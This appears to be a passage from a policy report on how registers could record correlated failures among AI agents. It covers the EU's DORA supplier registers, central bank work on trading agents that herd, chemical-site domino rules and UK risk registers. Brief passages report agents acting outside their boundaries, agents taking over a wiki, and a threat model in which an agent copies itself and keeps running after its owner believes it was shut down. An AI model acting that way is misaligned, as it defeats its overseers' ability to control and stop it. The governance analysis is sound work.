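The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms, stock exchanges and most other financial companies. Each must keep a "register of information" about its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). Firms list suppliers and services in this register, not harms, so it is not a risk register.

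The records pass through six steps:

1. Each firm fills in a set of linked tables. The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) cover the contract, the supplier and the business function that depends on it. For critical functions, the firm also states how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan and how badly it would suffer if the service stopped.
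2. The firm submits the register to its national supervisor every year. The European Banking Authority adds that it must also produce the register on request and give timely notice of planned contracts for critical functions.
3. National supervisors forward the registers to three EU authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets.
4. The three authorities combine the registers and assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.
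5. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, which can object in writing, and then publish a list.
6. They oversee the listed suppliers directly and check how well they manage their own risks.

The tables can be combined because all firms identify their suppliers by the same company codes. Firms also rank each supplier by its place in the chain. A direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on.

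| Bank | Critical function | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Loan approvals | A lending software firm | Cloud company X |
| Second | Fraud checks | A security firm | Cloud company X |
| Third | Payments | A payments software firm | Cloud company X |

Each bank can see its own dependence on company X, but only the supervisor can see that all three would stop together.

The first round of designations ended on 18 November 2025. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published by ESMA, the EU's securities authority, contains 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG, two telephone companies and several IT consultancies. The list is alphabetical and gives no ratings or reasons. ESMA's accompanying statement, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), describes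 the authorities' method but not why they designated any particular company.

Supervisors can also count failures across the whole industry, which no single bank could do. PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*, an article on a legal blog, reports that third parties caused almost a third of the major technology incidents that firms reported in 2025. These third parties include other financial firms and suppliers within a firm's own group. The figure is a share of incidents, so it doesn't give the chance that any one supplier will fail.

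The combined data can quickly go out of date. Only a limited number of companies had to submit their registers in 2026, according to *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*, published by Belgium's financial markets regulator, the FSMA. That may be enough for cloud contracts that last for years, but AI developers release new models every few months, and a firm can change the model behind its agent without signing a new contract.

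### Adding the models behind firms' agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are not among the 19 companies. The authorities have not explained why, but there are two likely reasons. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made little use of it in critical functions. Firms may also use a model through a cloud company, in which case their contract is with Amazon or Microsoft.

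The templates would need several changes before supervisors could use them to estimate a correlated failure among agents. The changes below are a proposal, not published guidance.

| What supervisors need to know | What firms file now | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which services are AI models | One of 19 service types, none of which is AI | A separate marker for AI models |
| Which model an agent uses | The code of the company that supplies it | The model's name, its version and the date of the last change |
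| Which model is behind a supplier's product | Subcontractors whose disruption would impair a service for a critical function | The model developer, whenever the agent can act on a critical function |
| What the agent may do | The function that the service supports | Spending or trading limits, and when a person must approve |
| Models that a firm downloads and runs itself | Probably nothing, because no supplier provides a service | A list of models in use, whether or not there is a contract |

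Without a marker, one bank might file a model as "software as a service" and another file the same model as "data analysis". The regulation lets firms add information for their own purposes in any format, so supervisors could not easily combine it. A compulsory field would require amending the regulation, which the Commission adopted from a draft by the three EU authorities.

Suppose 100 investment firms each use one trading agent, and ten software suppliers each serve ten of the firms. On Kohli's measure of concentration, the sum of squared market shares, the concentration of suppliers is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If 60 of the agents run on one model, 30 on a second and 10 on a third, the concentration of models is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. A supervisor whose register had no model field could measure only the concentration of suppliers, and would underestimate the market's concentration by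 a factor of more than four.

Shared risk rules drove most of the joint selling in Kohli's simulations, and even a complete list of models would leave them out. The supervisor would therefore also need each agent's rule for cutting its holdings. Firms will not want to publish these rules, because others could trade against them, but they can give them to a supervisor in confidence.

Registers based on contracts also leave out agents that belong to customers. Robinhood's 150,000 accounts with trading agents are in the US, but a European broker in the same position would have no ICT contract covering its customers' agents and so no reason to list them. The broker could count them for the supervisor if it could reliably recognise them.

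### What central banks did about trading agents in 2026

Supervisors had little data on trading agents at the start of the year. The Financial Stability Board had surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on firms' use of AI, usually through voluntary surveys with varying definitions. Few collected data on whether AI was making trades move together, and only a few asked firms to rank herding against other AI risks.

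The Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's criticism. In a letter to the committee published in April, the Bank described scenario analysis and simulations of herding by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave more detail on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could then deepen a market fall. Regulators therefore have to ask whether each firm uses its model properly and whether "the system can also observe and contain" the agents' behaviour. The Bank is running experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to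 find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

One question Breeden raised for that research was whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden proposed no trigger, date or responsible body in the speech, so press headlines about kill switches made the idea sound closer to a plan than it was. Designing the trigger is likely to be the hard part, since the existing pause for large US stocks never started in Wang and Saxena's fake-headline runs.

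According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. But in the speech, Breeden said that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action.

In the US, supervisors have so far mainly asked questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October based on unnamed sources, says the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators have questioned banks about their AI agents. They have asked what limits banks put on the agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace an agent's decisions, and how it would shut one down. Much of the questioning concerns agents that defend banks against hackers, not agents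 that trade.

Reuters also reports that supervisors are asking euro zone banks to map their use of AI, including AI from outside suppliers, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remain at some firms. This mapping is the closest supervisors have come to adding models to the DORA registers. The European Central Bank has set a firm deadline of the end of October 2026 for plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but not for the mapping.

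On 15 October, the Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board advises firms to decide in advance, based on risk, when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Board also dropped a line from its June draft advising firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the guidance that agents may act outside their intended boundaries and disrupt connected systems.

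That warning concerns interaction, but the remedy applies inside one firm. If every firm requires approval for sales above $100,000, and 400 agents each sell $50,000 of shares in response to the same headline, they sell $20 million in total without any person's approval. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned in August that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Agents that sell when prices fall would do the most damage in such a market.

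### Whether anyone has recorded the risk

Supervisors have described the risk of trading agents selling at the same time, but a description is only the first field of a register entry. The table shows what the public record contained for the other fields as of mid-October 2026.

| Part of the entry | Public record |
|---|---|
| Event | Agents respond alike to a trigger and deepen a market fall |
| Likelihood and severity | No figures |
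| Population indicator | The Financial Stability Board has suggested possible indicators, but few authorities collect data on correlated trading |
| Controls | Human approval inside firms; a market-wide halt is only a research question |
| Control owners | Each firm, for its own approvals; nobody for a halt |
| Holder | Nobody |
| Review date | None |

So nobody has publicly recorded a named body as the owner of this risk. Supervisors keep much of their work confidential, and the Bank of England may have a fuller internal entry. Two other measures come closer to assigning an owner, but for different risks. The DORA list gives the EU authorities a clear duty to oversee 19 suppliers, and the European Central Bank's deadline makes each bank responsible for its own recovery plan.

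The Bank of England could turn its simulations into a register entry without waiting for new rules. It would have to name itself or the FCA, which supervises British stock exchanges, as the holder. A suitable indicator might be the share of sell orders that come from AI agents while prices are falling. EU law already requires exchanges to make their members flag orders from trading algorithms, so a similar flag for AI agents would be a fairly small addition. Exchanges would be responsible for halting trading, and brokers for flagging customers' orders. The likelihood could remain a set of scenarios until there were real trades to measure.

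### The domino rule for chemical sites

DORA deals with many firms that depend on one supplier. Article 9 of the EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012, a chemical safety law, covers "domino effects", in which an accident at one site could cause or worsen an accident at a neighbouring site.

Suppose a fuel depot stands beside a fertiliser warehouse. Each operator may manage its own site well and still underestimate the danger, because neither knows exactly what the other stores. The directive divides the work between them and the authority:

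1. Each operator tells the authority which dangerous substances it holds and what it knows about its surroundings.
2. The authority uses these notices, inspections and further questions to identify groups of sites whose location and contents could make a major accident more likely or more serious.
3. If the authority knows something about the surroundings that an operator needs, it passes this on.
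4. The operators in a group must exchange suitable information, so that each can allow for the combined hazard in its safety policy and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover.

The authority decides who belongs to a domino group, but each operator remains responsible for its own site. A member cannot say that the entry belongs with someone else, as the kettle sellers could, because the authority has put it in the group.

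The 50 pharmacies whose ordering agents share a model would fit this scheme well. This is a proposal, and no regulator has announced a plan to apply the scheme to them.

| Task | Chemical sites | Ordering agents |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Substances on site and known neighbours | Each agent's model, supplier and backup |
| Identify the group | Distance between sites, and the quantities they hold | Shared models and wholesalers, and the number of patients who depend on them |
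| Inform | Facts about the surroundings that an operator lacks | The fact that 50 pharmacies use the same model |
| Plan together | Safety policies and emergency plans | Staggered updates, backups on other models, and a telephone rota with the wholesaler |
| Warn others | The public and nearby sites outside the directive | Hospitals and doctors in the region |

Joint planning matters because moving some pharmacies to a different model can make shortages more likely. Suppose 25 of the 50 pharmacies move to a second model that fails as often as the first. Each joint failure now affects 25 pharmacies instead of 50, but joint failures happen about 3.6 days a year instead of 1.8 because either model can fail. Patients go without medicines once ten pharmacies fail together, so the region has twice as many days on which that could happen. If every pharmacy instead kept a backup agent on a different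 model, a joint failure would require both models to fail on the same day. If the models failed independently, that would happen about once in 110 years.

The comparison with chemical sites is limited because sites stay where they are, whereas an agent can join a group overnight when its supplier changes the model. The authority would therefore need a rule for membership, such as "any pharmacy whose agent runs on a model used by at least ten other pharmacies in the region", and would have to reapply it whenever firms reported a change.

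Exchanging information is also harder between rivals. Two chemical companies can safely describe their storage tanks to each other, but investment firms that exchanged the price levels at which their agents sell could exploit what they learned. The authority would therefore have to do more itself. It could tell a firm that many other agents sell at about the same level as the firm's own, without naming them, and ask it to choose a different setting. Exchange is least suitable for pricing agents, since rival sellers should not share pricing plans at all.

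### Where a sector register falls short

Many industries have no supervisor of this kind. DORA works because a financial firm needs a licence, and the authority that grants it can demand records. Nobody licenses the sellers of kettles or phone chargers. A competition authority could hold the charger entry after a complaint, but it would be poorly placed to notice the problem, since it does not receive weekly prices.

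A supervisor may also record a risk that it cannot reduce. Under DORA, the EU authorities can inspect a listed supplier and recommend changes, but they cannot order the supplier to make them. If it refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service. This power would be awkward to use against a popular AI model, because forcing 200 banks to switch it off on the same day would cause the joint failure that the register entry was meant to prevent, unless the banks had already tested a replacement. The Financial Stability Board has even less power, because its decisions are not binding.

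An entry for a risk that the register's holder lacks the legal power to address can still be useful if it names the missing power, the measure that would work and the party that could carry it out. A government can then decide whether to grant the power. Rating the risk lower because the holder cannot act on it would hide why the power is needed.

Supervisors have mixed incentives too. Breeden described the Bank's job as enabling firms to adopt AI responsibly as well as managing the risks. An authority that wants adoption to succeed might be slow to publish a high rating, and it would also worry that the rating could unsettle a market. An outside assessor, like the one in rail law, would be a sensible check.

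Breeden suggested that agents could help central banks monitor the financial system, perhaps with a simulated copy of it. If those agents ran on the same models as the traders' agents, they might misread a fake headline in the same way and report that the selling was justified. A supervisor should therefore record which models its own monitoring depends on, as it would ask a bank to do.

The hardest limit to overcome is that general-purpose agents work across industries. A household's assistant might move savings between banks, order a prescription and rebook a flight in one afternoon. If the model behind it failed, the financial supervisor would record a problem with payments, the health regulator a problem with prescriptions and the aviation regulator a problem with bookings. Each might reasonably rate its own part as minor. But a hospital could be unable to pay its wholesaler and order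 medicines at the same time, and neither the financial supervisor's entry nor the health regulator's would include that combination.

If health regulators identified suppliers by the same company codes as financial supervisors, a computer could easily match the two sets of records, but someone would still need the legal right to see both.

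## Whether a system-level register is needed

When the failure of one AI model leaves a hospital unable to pay its wholesaler or order medicines, no sector's register records the whole problem. A system-level register, kept by a national or international body for risks that cross industries, could record all of it. It would cost money and collect sensitive information in one place, so it needs to do something that firms and sector authorities cannot.

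### Failures that cross every boundary

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes an imaginary disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major provider that many of the world's biggest internet services depend on. Many companies' AI agents automatically start up servers at other cloud companies, whose own agents react to the surge in demand. Hundreds of people die and stock markets lose trillions of dollars.

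The story is fiction and is not evidence of how likely such a failure is, but a simple example shows how one could happen. Suppose one cloud company serves 40 hospitals, banks and airlines, and its rivals together have room for 20 more customers of that size. Each of the 40 has an agent that moves its systems to a rival if the cloud company fails. Each tests the move on an ordinary day, and it works because no other customer is moving. In a real outage, all 40 agents try to move at once, and 20 fail because the rivals are full.

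All 40 registers would list the outage and a tested control for it. The shortage is an interaction risk under the sorting test, because each agent succeeds when it moves alone. To find it, somebody would have to compare the backup plans of hospitals, banks and airlines with the spare capacity of rival cloud companies. The financial supervisor could see the banks' plans and the health regulator could see the hospitals', but neither could see the total demand.

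The closest real event is the 2024 fault in software from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted airlines, transport networks and public services around the world. A failure this broad is therefore rated "seen in deployment" for ordinary software, but "argued only" for agents that worsen an outage by reacting to it.

Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at controls. Operators have no way to agree on a joint halt. Stock markets can halt trading, software libraries can withdraw a bad release, and computer emergency teams coordinate between companies during attacks, but nobody has combined these techniques into a halt that works across platforms.

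They find other gaps on the open web. The technical standards for identifying agents are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, and Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, solved it by issuing the certificates that browsers check. Nobody is in a position to notice when a small group of agents gains a disproportionate share of computing power or influence, either. In the extreme case, an agent copies itself and obtains its own computing power, and the copies keep running when the owner believes they have been shut down.

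Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not propose a register. Closing the gaps requires someone to bring operators together, write standards and pay for shared services, and a register does none of this. It could only keep each gap on record, with a named body that has to report progress. This would be a modest benefit, but no body has taken on that role for the cross-platform halt.

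Some harms may not belong to any industry. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned a reward for picking the same name as their partner. The groups settled on shared conventions, and a group could strongly prefer one name even when no agent did so by itself. That preference is emergent by the sorting test. The names were harmless, but a convention about what counts as a serious offer could affect jobs, housing and trade at once. A sector authority would see only the effects in its own sector.

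### The case against

Firms still rarely connect their agents, and even the attack on Hugging Face involved only one company's agents, so practitioners could object that the register would be nearly empty. This is a good reason to keep it small, but the 40 cloud customers could cause a shortage even if their agents were not connected.

Others trust existing regulators. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed that expert regulators apply common principles in their own fields. The government would hold back from new laws until it understood the risks, because acting too early could sacrifice benefits and leave it unable to adapt. Regulators do respond to events; Britain's data protection regulator was monitoring the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents in August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*.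 But DSIT also set up a central function to address gaps between regulators, so even a government committed to the sector approach saw a need to look across sectors.

Existing law may also be enough, since people who are harmed can sue. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) reproduces part of the abstract of a forthcoming law article, which warns that an injured person may be unable to trace an agent's principal (the person or company it acts for), and that in some cases there may be no principal. If courts can close this gap, a register is less necessary. But lawsuits come after the harm that a register is supposed to help prevent.

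The introduction to *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, notes that laws deal with individuals and organisations, and raises the question of how they should treat a swarm, a large group of agents. A register would have the same difficulty naming a control owner for a swarm. One possible answer is List's concept of group agency, which treats a company or a state as an agent with its own goals. Until the law accepts something like it for swarms, a register can assign a measure only to a person or an organisation.

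A further objection is that a register without powers changes nothing. In their *Noema* essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) give an example that helps to explain why. A hundred fishing boats receive a radio warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer crews will probably obey the next warning. They argue that researchers should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents meet as in the behaviour of each family of models.

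Their argument supports system-level oversight, but it also counts against a register that only gives warnings. If a register warned the 40 cloud customers about the shortage and asked them to wait their turn, those that ignored the request would get the 20 places.

Security specialists worry instead that a register of shared weaknesses would help attackers. An entry about the cloud companies would show them which one to bring down to overload the rest. Governments cannot promise to keep such a register safe. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that a cyberattack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled it. A register could store the names of shared suppliers separately from the description of each weakness, but anyone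 analysing the risk would eventually have to combine them.

Finally, some critics would prefer a ban. Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that large swarms should be outlawed because people can supervise only a small group of agents, perhaps fewer than ten. A ban could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not affect ten charger sellers with one pricing agent each, or 40 cloud customers with one backup agent each, because none of them runs a swarm. It would mostly apply to agents controlled by a single company, where it is easiest to find a holder for the risk.

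### What became of the UK's register

The UK has tried a cross-economy register, and most of what is public about it comes from ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. The government promised a central risk function in a March 2023 policy paper. DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function that autumn and introduced an AI Risk Register the same year.

In February 2024, DSIT promised targeted consultations on the register. Shortly afterwards, a member of parliament asked how many risks it contained. The answer, on the website Parallel Parliament, gave no number but said that publication would start in spring 2024. It also said that the Central AI Risk Function owned the register and ran the process of identifying and assessing risks, while other departments, agencies and regulators owned the risks. This division is close to the distinction between a holder and a control owner.

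In December 2024, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government elected that July would introduce the register that its predecessor had announced. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied that the register had existed since 2023 and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He gave no publication date, and the register does not seem to have been published since.

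The register still existed in February 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of parliament, asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, would include loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to this but said that DSIT's register already included these scenarios and covered national security, defence, the economy and society.

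The UK built a system-level register and gave it a holder, but nobody outside government can tell whether it has an entry on interaction between agents, whether the departments have accepted their risks, or how often anyone updates it. Secrecy may be sensible for some entries, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the project has succeeded, which limits the project's value as a precedent.

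The register's sources are another weakness. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Central AI Risk Function. This could reveal that three departments depend on the same model, but it would not show the backup plans of private hospitals, banks or airlines. There is no public indication that firms have a duty to contribute.

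### How national risk documents treat AI

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It is meant for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary organisations. The public version leaves out some information, and the 2023 edition gives national security and commercial confidentiality as possible reasons.

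That edition was the first to include AI. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* reports that the edition classed AI as a long-term threat, rather than an acute one such as a terrorist attack, and contained no detailed assessment. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reports that Darren Jones, then an opposition member of parliament, complained that AI was "barely mentioned".

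In July 2025 the UK government moved long-term risks into a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It has one chapter on the effects of AI and another on the dominance of global technology companies and the concentration of risk. A correlated failure among agents belongs in both, since many organisations that rely on one company's model would fail together. According to a summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, the document warns that only coordinated work across sectors can address such connected challenges.

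By July 2026 Jones was a senior minister, and the government had published a new edition of the National Risk Register. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*, the new edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, police systems and national data infrastructure. The government linked these to the growing power of AI tools. The edition also has a new category for widespread technology failures like the CrowdStrike outage.

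Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 1% to more than 25% for a digital outage, and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Ranges this wide probably cover several kinds of outage, and they are too broad to help anyone decide how much to spend on preventing a particular one.

The national entry would still be useful for the cloud shortage. It describes the consequences, such as the loss of communications, transport and financial systems, and emergency planners need paper procedures and spare equipment whatever the cause. But to prevent the shortage, somebody has to know that 40 agents will compete for 20 places. That cause needs its own entry, which could link to the national one so that officials do not have to estimate the damage twice.

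### Combining platforms' own assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act has a stronger method because it obliges companies to supply the material. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks from their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Under Article 35(2), a board of national regulators, working with the European Commission, publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks, with best practices for reducing them.

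The board published the first report in late 2025. It mainly compiled the kinds of risk that platforms and other sources had identified and the measures platforms had taken. Each platform remained responsible for its own risks, because Article 35(2) gives the board no power to assign responsibility for a shared risk.

The word "recurrent" causes a problem when applied to interaction risks. Suppose one group uses 900 agents to post fake reviews, 300 on each of three marketplaces, and each marketplace rates its 300 as minor. A summary of the three companies' assessments could easily miss that the same group was behind all the reviews. To show the link, the companies would have to report something that matches across their files, such as the accounts' supplier or payment details, much as banks identify suppliers by common codes.

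The article also allows the board to use other sources, including independent audits and the data that platforms must make available to approved researchers. Those sources may matter more for interaction risks than the platforms' own assessments, because a researcher with data from all three marketplaces could find the group of 900, which none of the marketplaces would find alone.

### Catalogues and registers

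People often use "risk register" for documents that only describe risks, such as the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its researchers started in 2024 with more than 700 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, sorted them by cause and subject, and later added a category for multi-agent risks. The repository can help a risk team notice a kind of failure it overlooked. But nobody at MIT has to act when one of these risks occurs, for example if the price of phone chargers rises.

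The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. According to Reid and colleagues, its second edition greatly expanded the section on agents, and found that people have fewer chances to step in when agents fail and that interaction between agents adds risks. A register entry could cite the report as evidence, though the report does not set out what any organisation should do.

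| Document | Who supplies the content | Who has to act | Use for an interaction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Researchers, from published work | Nobody | Finding kinds of failure that a risk team has missed |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Scientists, from research | Nobody | Evidence for an entry |
| UK National Risk Register | Government | Government departments and emergency planners | Severity of a national failure |
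| UK AI Risk Register | DSIT, with other departments | Departments, agencies and regulators | Possibly a full entry, but the public cannot see it |
| Digital Services Act report | Platforms, regulators and outside sources | Each platform, for its own service | Patterns across several platforms |

Catalogues are cheaper than registers and easier to correct in public, and they are enough for a team that only wants to know what might go wrong. They become a problem when a government publishes one and treats the risk as dealt with.

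### Three possible designs

The designs below are proposals, and the cloud shortage shows how they differ. The costs are rough illustrations that assume £100,000 a year for each member of staff.

A university or a government institute could run a **public catalogue**. Five people could maintain it for £500,000 a year, with no new law. They would rely on published research and known incidents, so the catalogue would leave out most near misses. An entry could explain how backup agents might all compete for the same servers, and a careful hospital might then ask its backup supplier how many other customers have the same plan. But the entry would not contain the figures of 40 and 20.

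A confidential register fed by firms could record the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Firms would report their shared suppliers and models, their backup plans and the dates of failures, in a common format. They would need either a legal duty to report or enough legal protection to make them willing. The law would also have to let regulators share the data with one another, prevent rival firms from seeing it and limit public requests for it. Twenty staff and secure systems might cost £3 million a year. If 1,000 firms each spent ten working days a year on their reports at £500 a day, that would add £5 million, so firms would bear most of the cost.

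The British government is moving slowly towards part of this. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro, October 2026) reported that the government was considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that reporting might apply only to victims, such as the operators of essential services. From victims' reports alone, the register's holder would learn that 20 hospitals and banks had gone offline, but not that their agents had all followed the same rule.

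The planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would separately require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The cloud shortage might not qualify, because no attack caused it.

A **body with power to assign owners** could also deal with the shortage once it was found. The other designs can warn the 40 customers, but no customer will volunteer to move last. This body could set the order in which they move, with hospitals first, or require cloud companies to reserve places. It would need a law that defines which organisations it can instruct, how they can appeal and who pays if a halt turns out to be unnecessary. It would probably cost tens of millions a year. For comparison, Associated Press reports that the US government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly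 an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. That would put the British budget near $80 million, though the institute studies and tests models and does not regulate companies.

| | Public catalogue | Confidential register | Body that assigns owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | None | Duty or protection for reports; rules on sharing and secrecy | A statute with powers, appeals and compensation |
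| Data | Published research and incidents | Firms' suppliers, models, backups and failures | The same, plus current data during an emergency |
| Cost a year | £0.5 million | £3 million, and £5 million for firms | Tens of millions |
| Interaction risks it would catch | Known kinds of failure, without particular cases | Correlated failures and cascades among firms that report | The same, and it could act when no firm will go first |
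| Likely to miss | Near misses; most specific cases | Price rises that benefit the firms; agents with no known owner | Agents with no known owner; companies beyond its legal reach |

A confidential register would miss many price rises, because the sellers gain from them and have little reason to report them. Conventions that emerge among agents across many fields are hard to catch with any of these designs, since firms may not know they are following one. Researchers would have to test groups of agents and pass on what they found.

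Baronchelli objects to putting every power in one institution and considers a market, where different institutions hold different powers, a better model. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. As a practical test, Baronchelli suggests asking whether a person harmed by many agents together can reach somebody with the authority to put it right.

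A confidential register could have the power to name a risk's holder without the power to order a remedy, which would stay with existing regulators. If the cloud shortage appeared in its data, it could name the regulator of data centres as the holder, and the regulators of hospitals, banks and airlines would become control owners. A hospital that lost its systems would then know whom to ask. This arrangement would cost a few million pounds a year, which is easier to justify than a large new body while the evidence for cross-industry failures among agents is still "argued only".

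National borders would limit all of this. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that much of the technology the country will depend on comes from abroad. A British body could instruct a foreign cloud company's British business, but it might not be able to see spare capacity in another country or inspect how a foreign developer trained a model.

An international register would have wider reach but would need governments to agree. Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. One of his four aims for an international agreement is for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Associated Press contrasts this with US President Donald Trump's dismissal of the need for international guardrails. Without American participation, an international register would lack a legal right to data from many of the largest developers and cloud companies.

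## Reviewing, transferring and auditing entries

An entry describes a set of agents on the day it was written. The phone-charger entry records ten sellers on 1 October 2026, and any of them could change its agent the next night. A review date alone would leave the entry wrong for months, so the holder also needs a list of events that reopen it.

### Events that reopen an entry

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, recommends continuous alerts as well as regular evaluations for a single high-risk system, according to *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Interaction risks need both too, but the changes that matter happen across many agents. The triggers below are a proposal.

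| Event | Who is likely to notice first | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents adopt a new model | The model developer, or whoever collects declarations of models | Number of agents on each model; estimate of joint failures |
| Agents make up a larger share of users | The platform operator | Conditions; how often agents meet |
| Agents start to use a new protocol | The operator or a software supplier | Shared medium; meaning of each field; what each party can see |
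| A similar incident happens elsewhere | Anyone who follows incident reports | Causes, controls and evidence grade |

Each event needs a numerical threshold, such as "one model's share rises by ten percentage points", or people will argue about whether it has happened. The effect of a growing share of agents among users is easy to underestimate. If the share doubles from 20% to 40%, the chance that both sides of a random encounter are agents rises from 4% to 16%.

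Reid and colleagues warn that vendors may implement a new protocol differently even if everyone adopts it, and no institution clearly has the job of making their identity systems work together.

An incident elsewhere may raise the evidence grade from "seen in experiment" to "seen in deployment", but it is weak evidence of how often the failure will happen in the holder's own market. Official reports can also arrive late. TNW reports that OpenAI has told the European Commission about the German wiki its agents took over in the spring, but that the Commission would not say when it received the report.

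*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points to the related legal difficulty of deciding when an agent's gradual change in behaviour becomes a "substantial modification" of the system. A holder need not settle that question, because the entry reopens if the indicator moves or a condition changes.

### Setting a threshold for the charger price

The charger entry's indicator is the median price at the ten sellers, minus any rise in costs since the agents arrived. To choose a trigger, the marketplace needs to know how much this figure moved before then. Suppose it averaged $10.00 over the previous year, with a standard deviation of 12 cents from week to week. The marketplace could set three triggers:

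| Trigger | Response | False alarms for one product | Overcharge if the price stays at the trigger for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly figure above $10.20 | A person checks costs and recent changes to agents | 2.5 a year | $730,000 |
| Weekly figure above $10.36 | Block automated price rises for two weeks | One in 14 years | $1.3 million |
| 13-week average above $10.10 | Reopen the entry and repeat the joint test | One in 185 years | $365,000 |

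The false-alarm rates are calculated as if weekly movements followed a bell curve and were independent of one another. Real prices tend to stay high or low for several weeks, so the marketplace should test the triggers on past data before relying on them.

The 13-week average can have a lower trigger because random movements partly cancel out. It catches a small, lasting overcharge that would rarely set off the weekly checks. A marketplace that applied the $10.36 rule, suitably scaled, across 500 products would wrongly block price rises about 35 times a year. It could reduce these errors by requiring two high weeks in a row before acting, but it would then respond more slowly.

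The baseline should stay fixed. If the marketplace reset it every quarter, sellers' agents could add 10 cents a quarter and reach $11 in two and a half years without setting off any triggers.

### Transferring an entry

Suppose a pharmacy notices that its ordering agent failed on the same two days as a neighbour's. The wholesaler would be better placed to hold the entry, because it could count the missing orders from all 50 pharmacies that use the model. The procedure proposed below builds on the rail rule, under which a hazard stays open with the sender until the other company accepts it.

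1. The pharmacy opens an entry, gives it a reference number and proposes the wholesaler as holder. It names the controls it wants from the wholesaler and sets a date for an answer.
2. It attaches the evidence: the dates of the failures, the model and version behind each agent, and a note that it cannot see the other 48 pharmacies.
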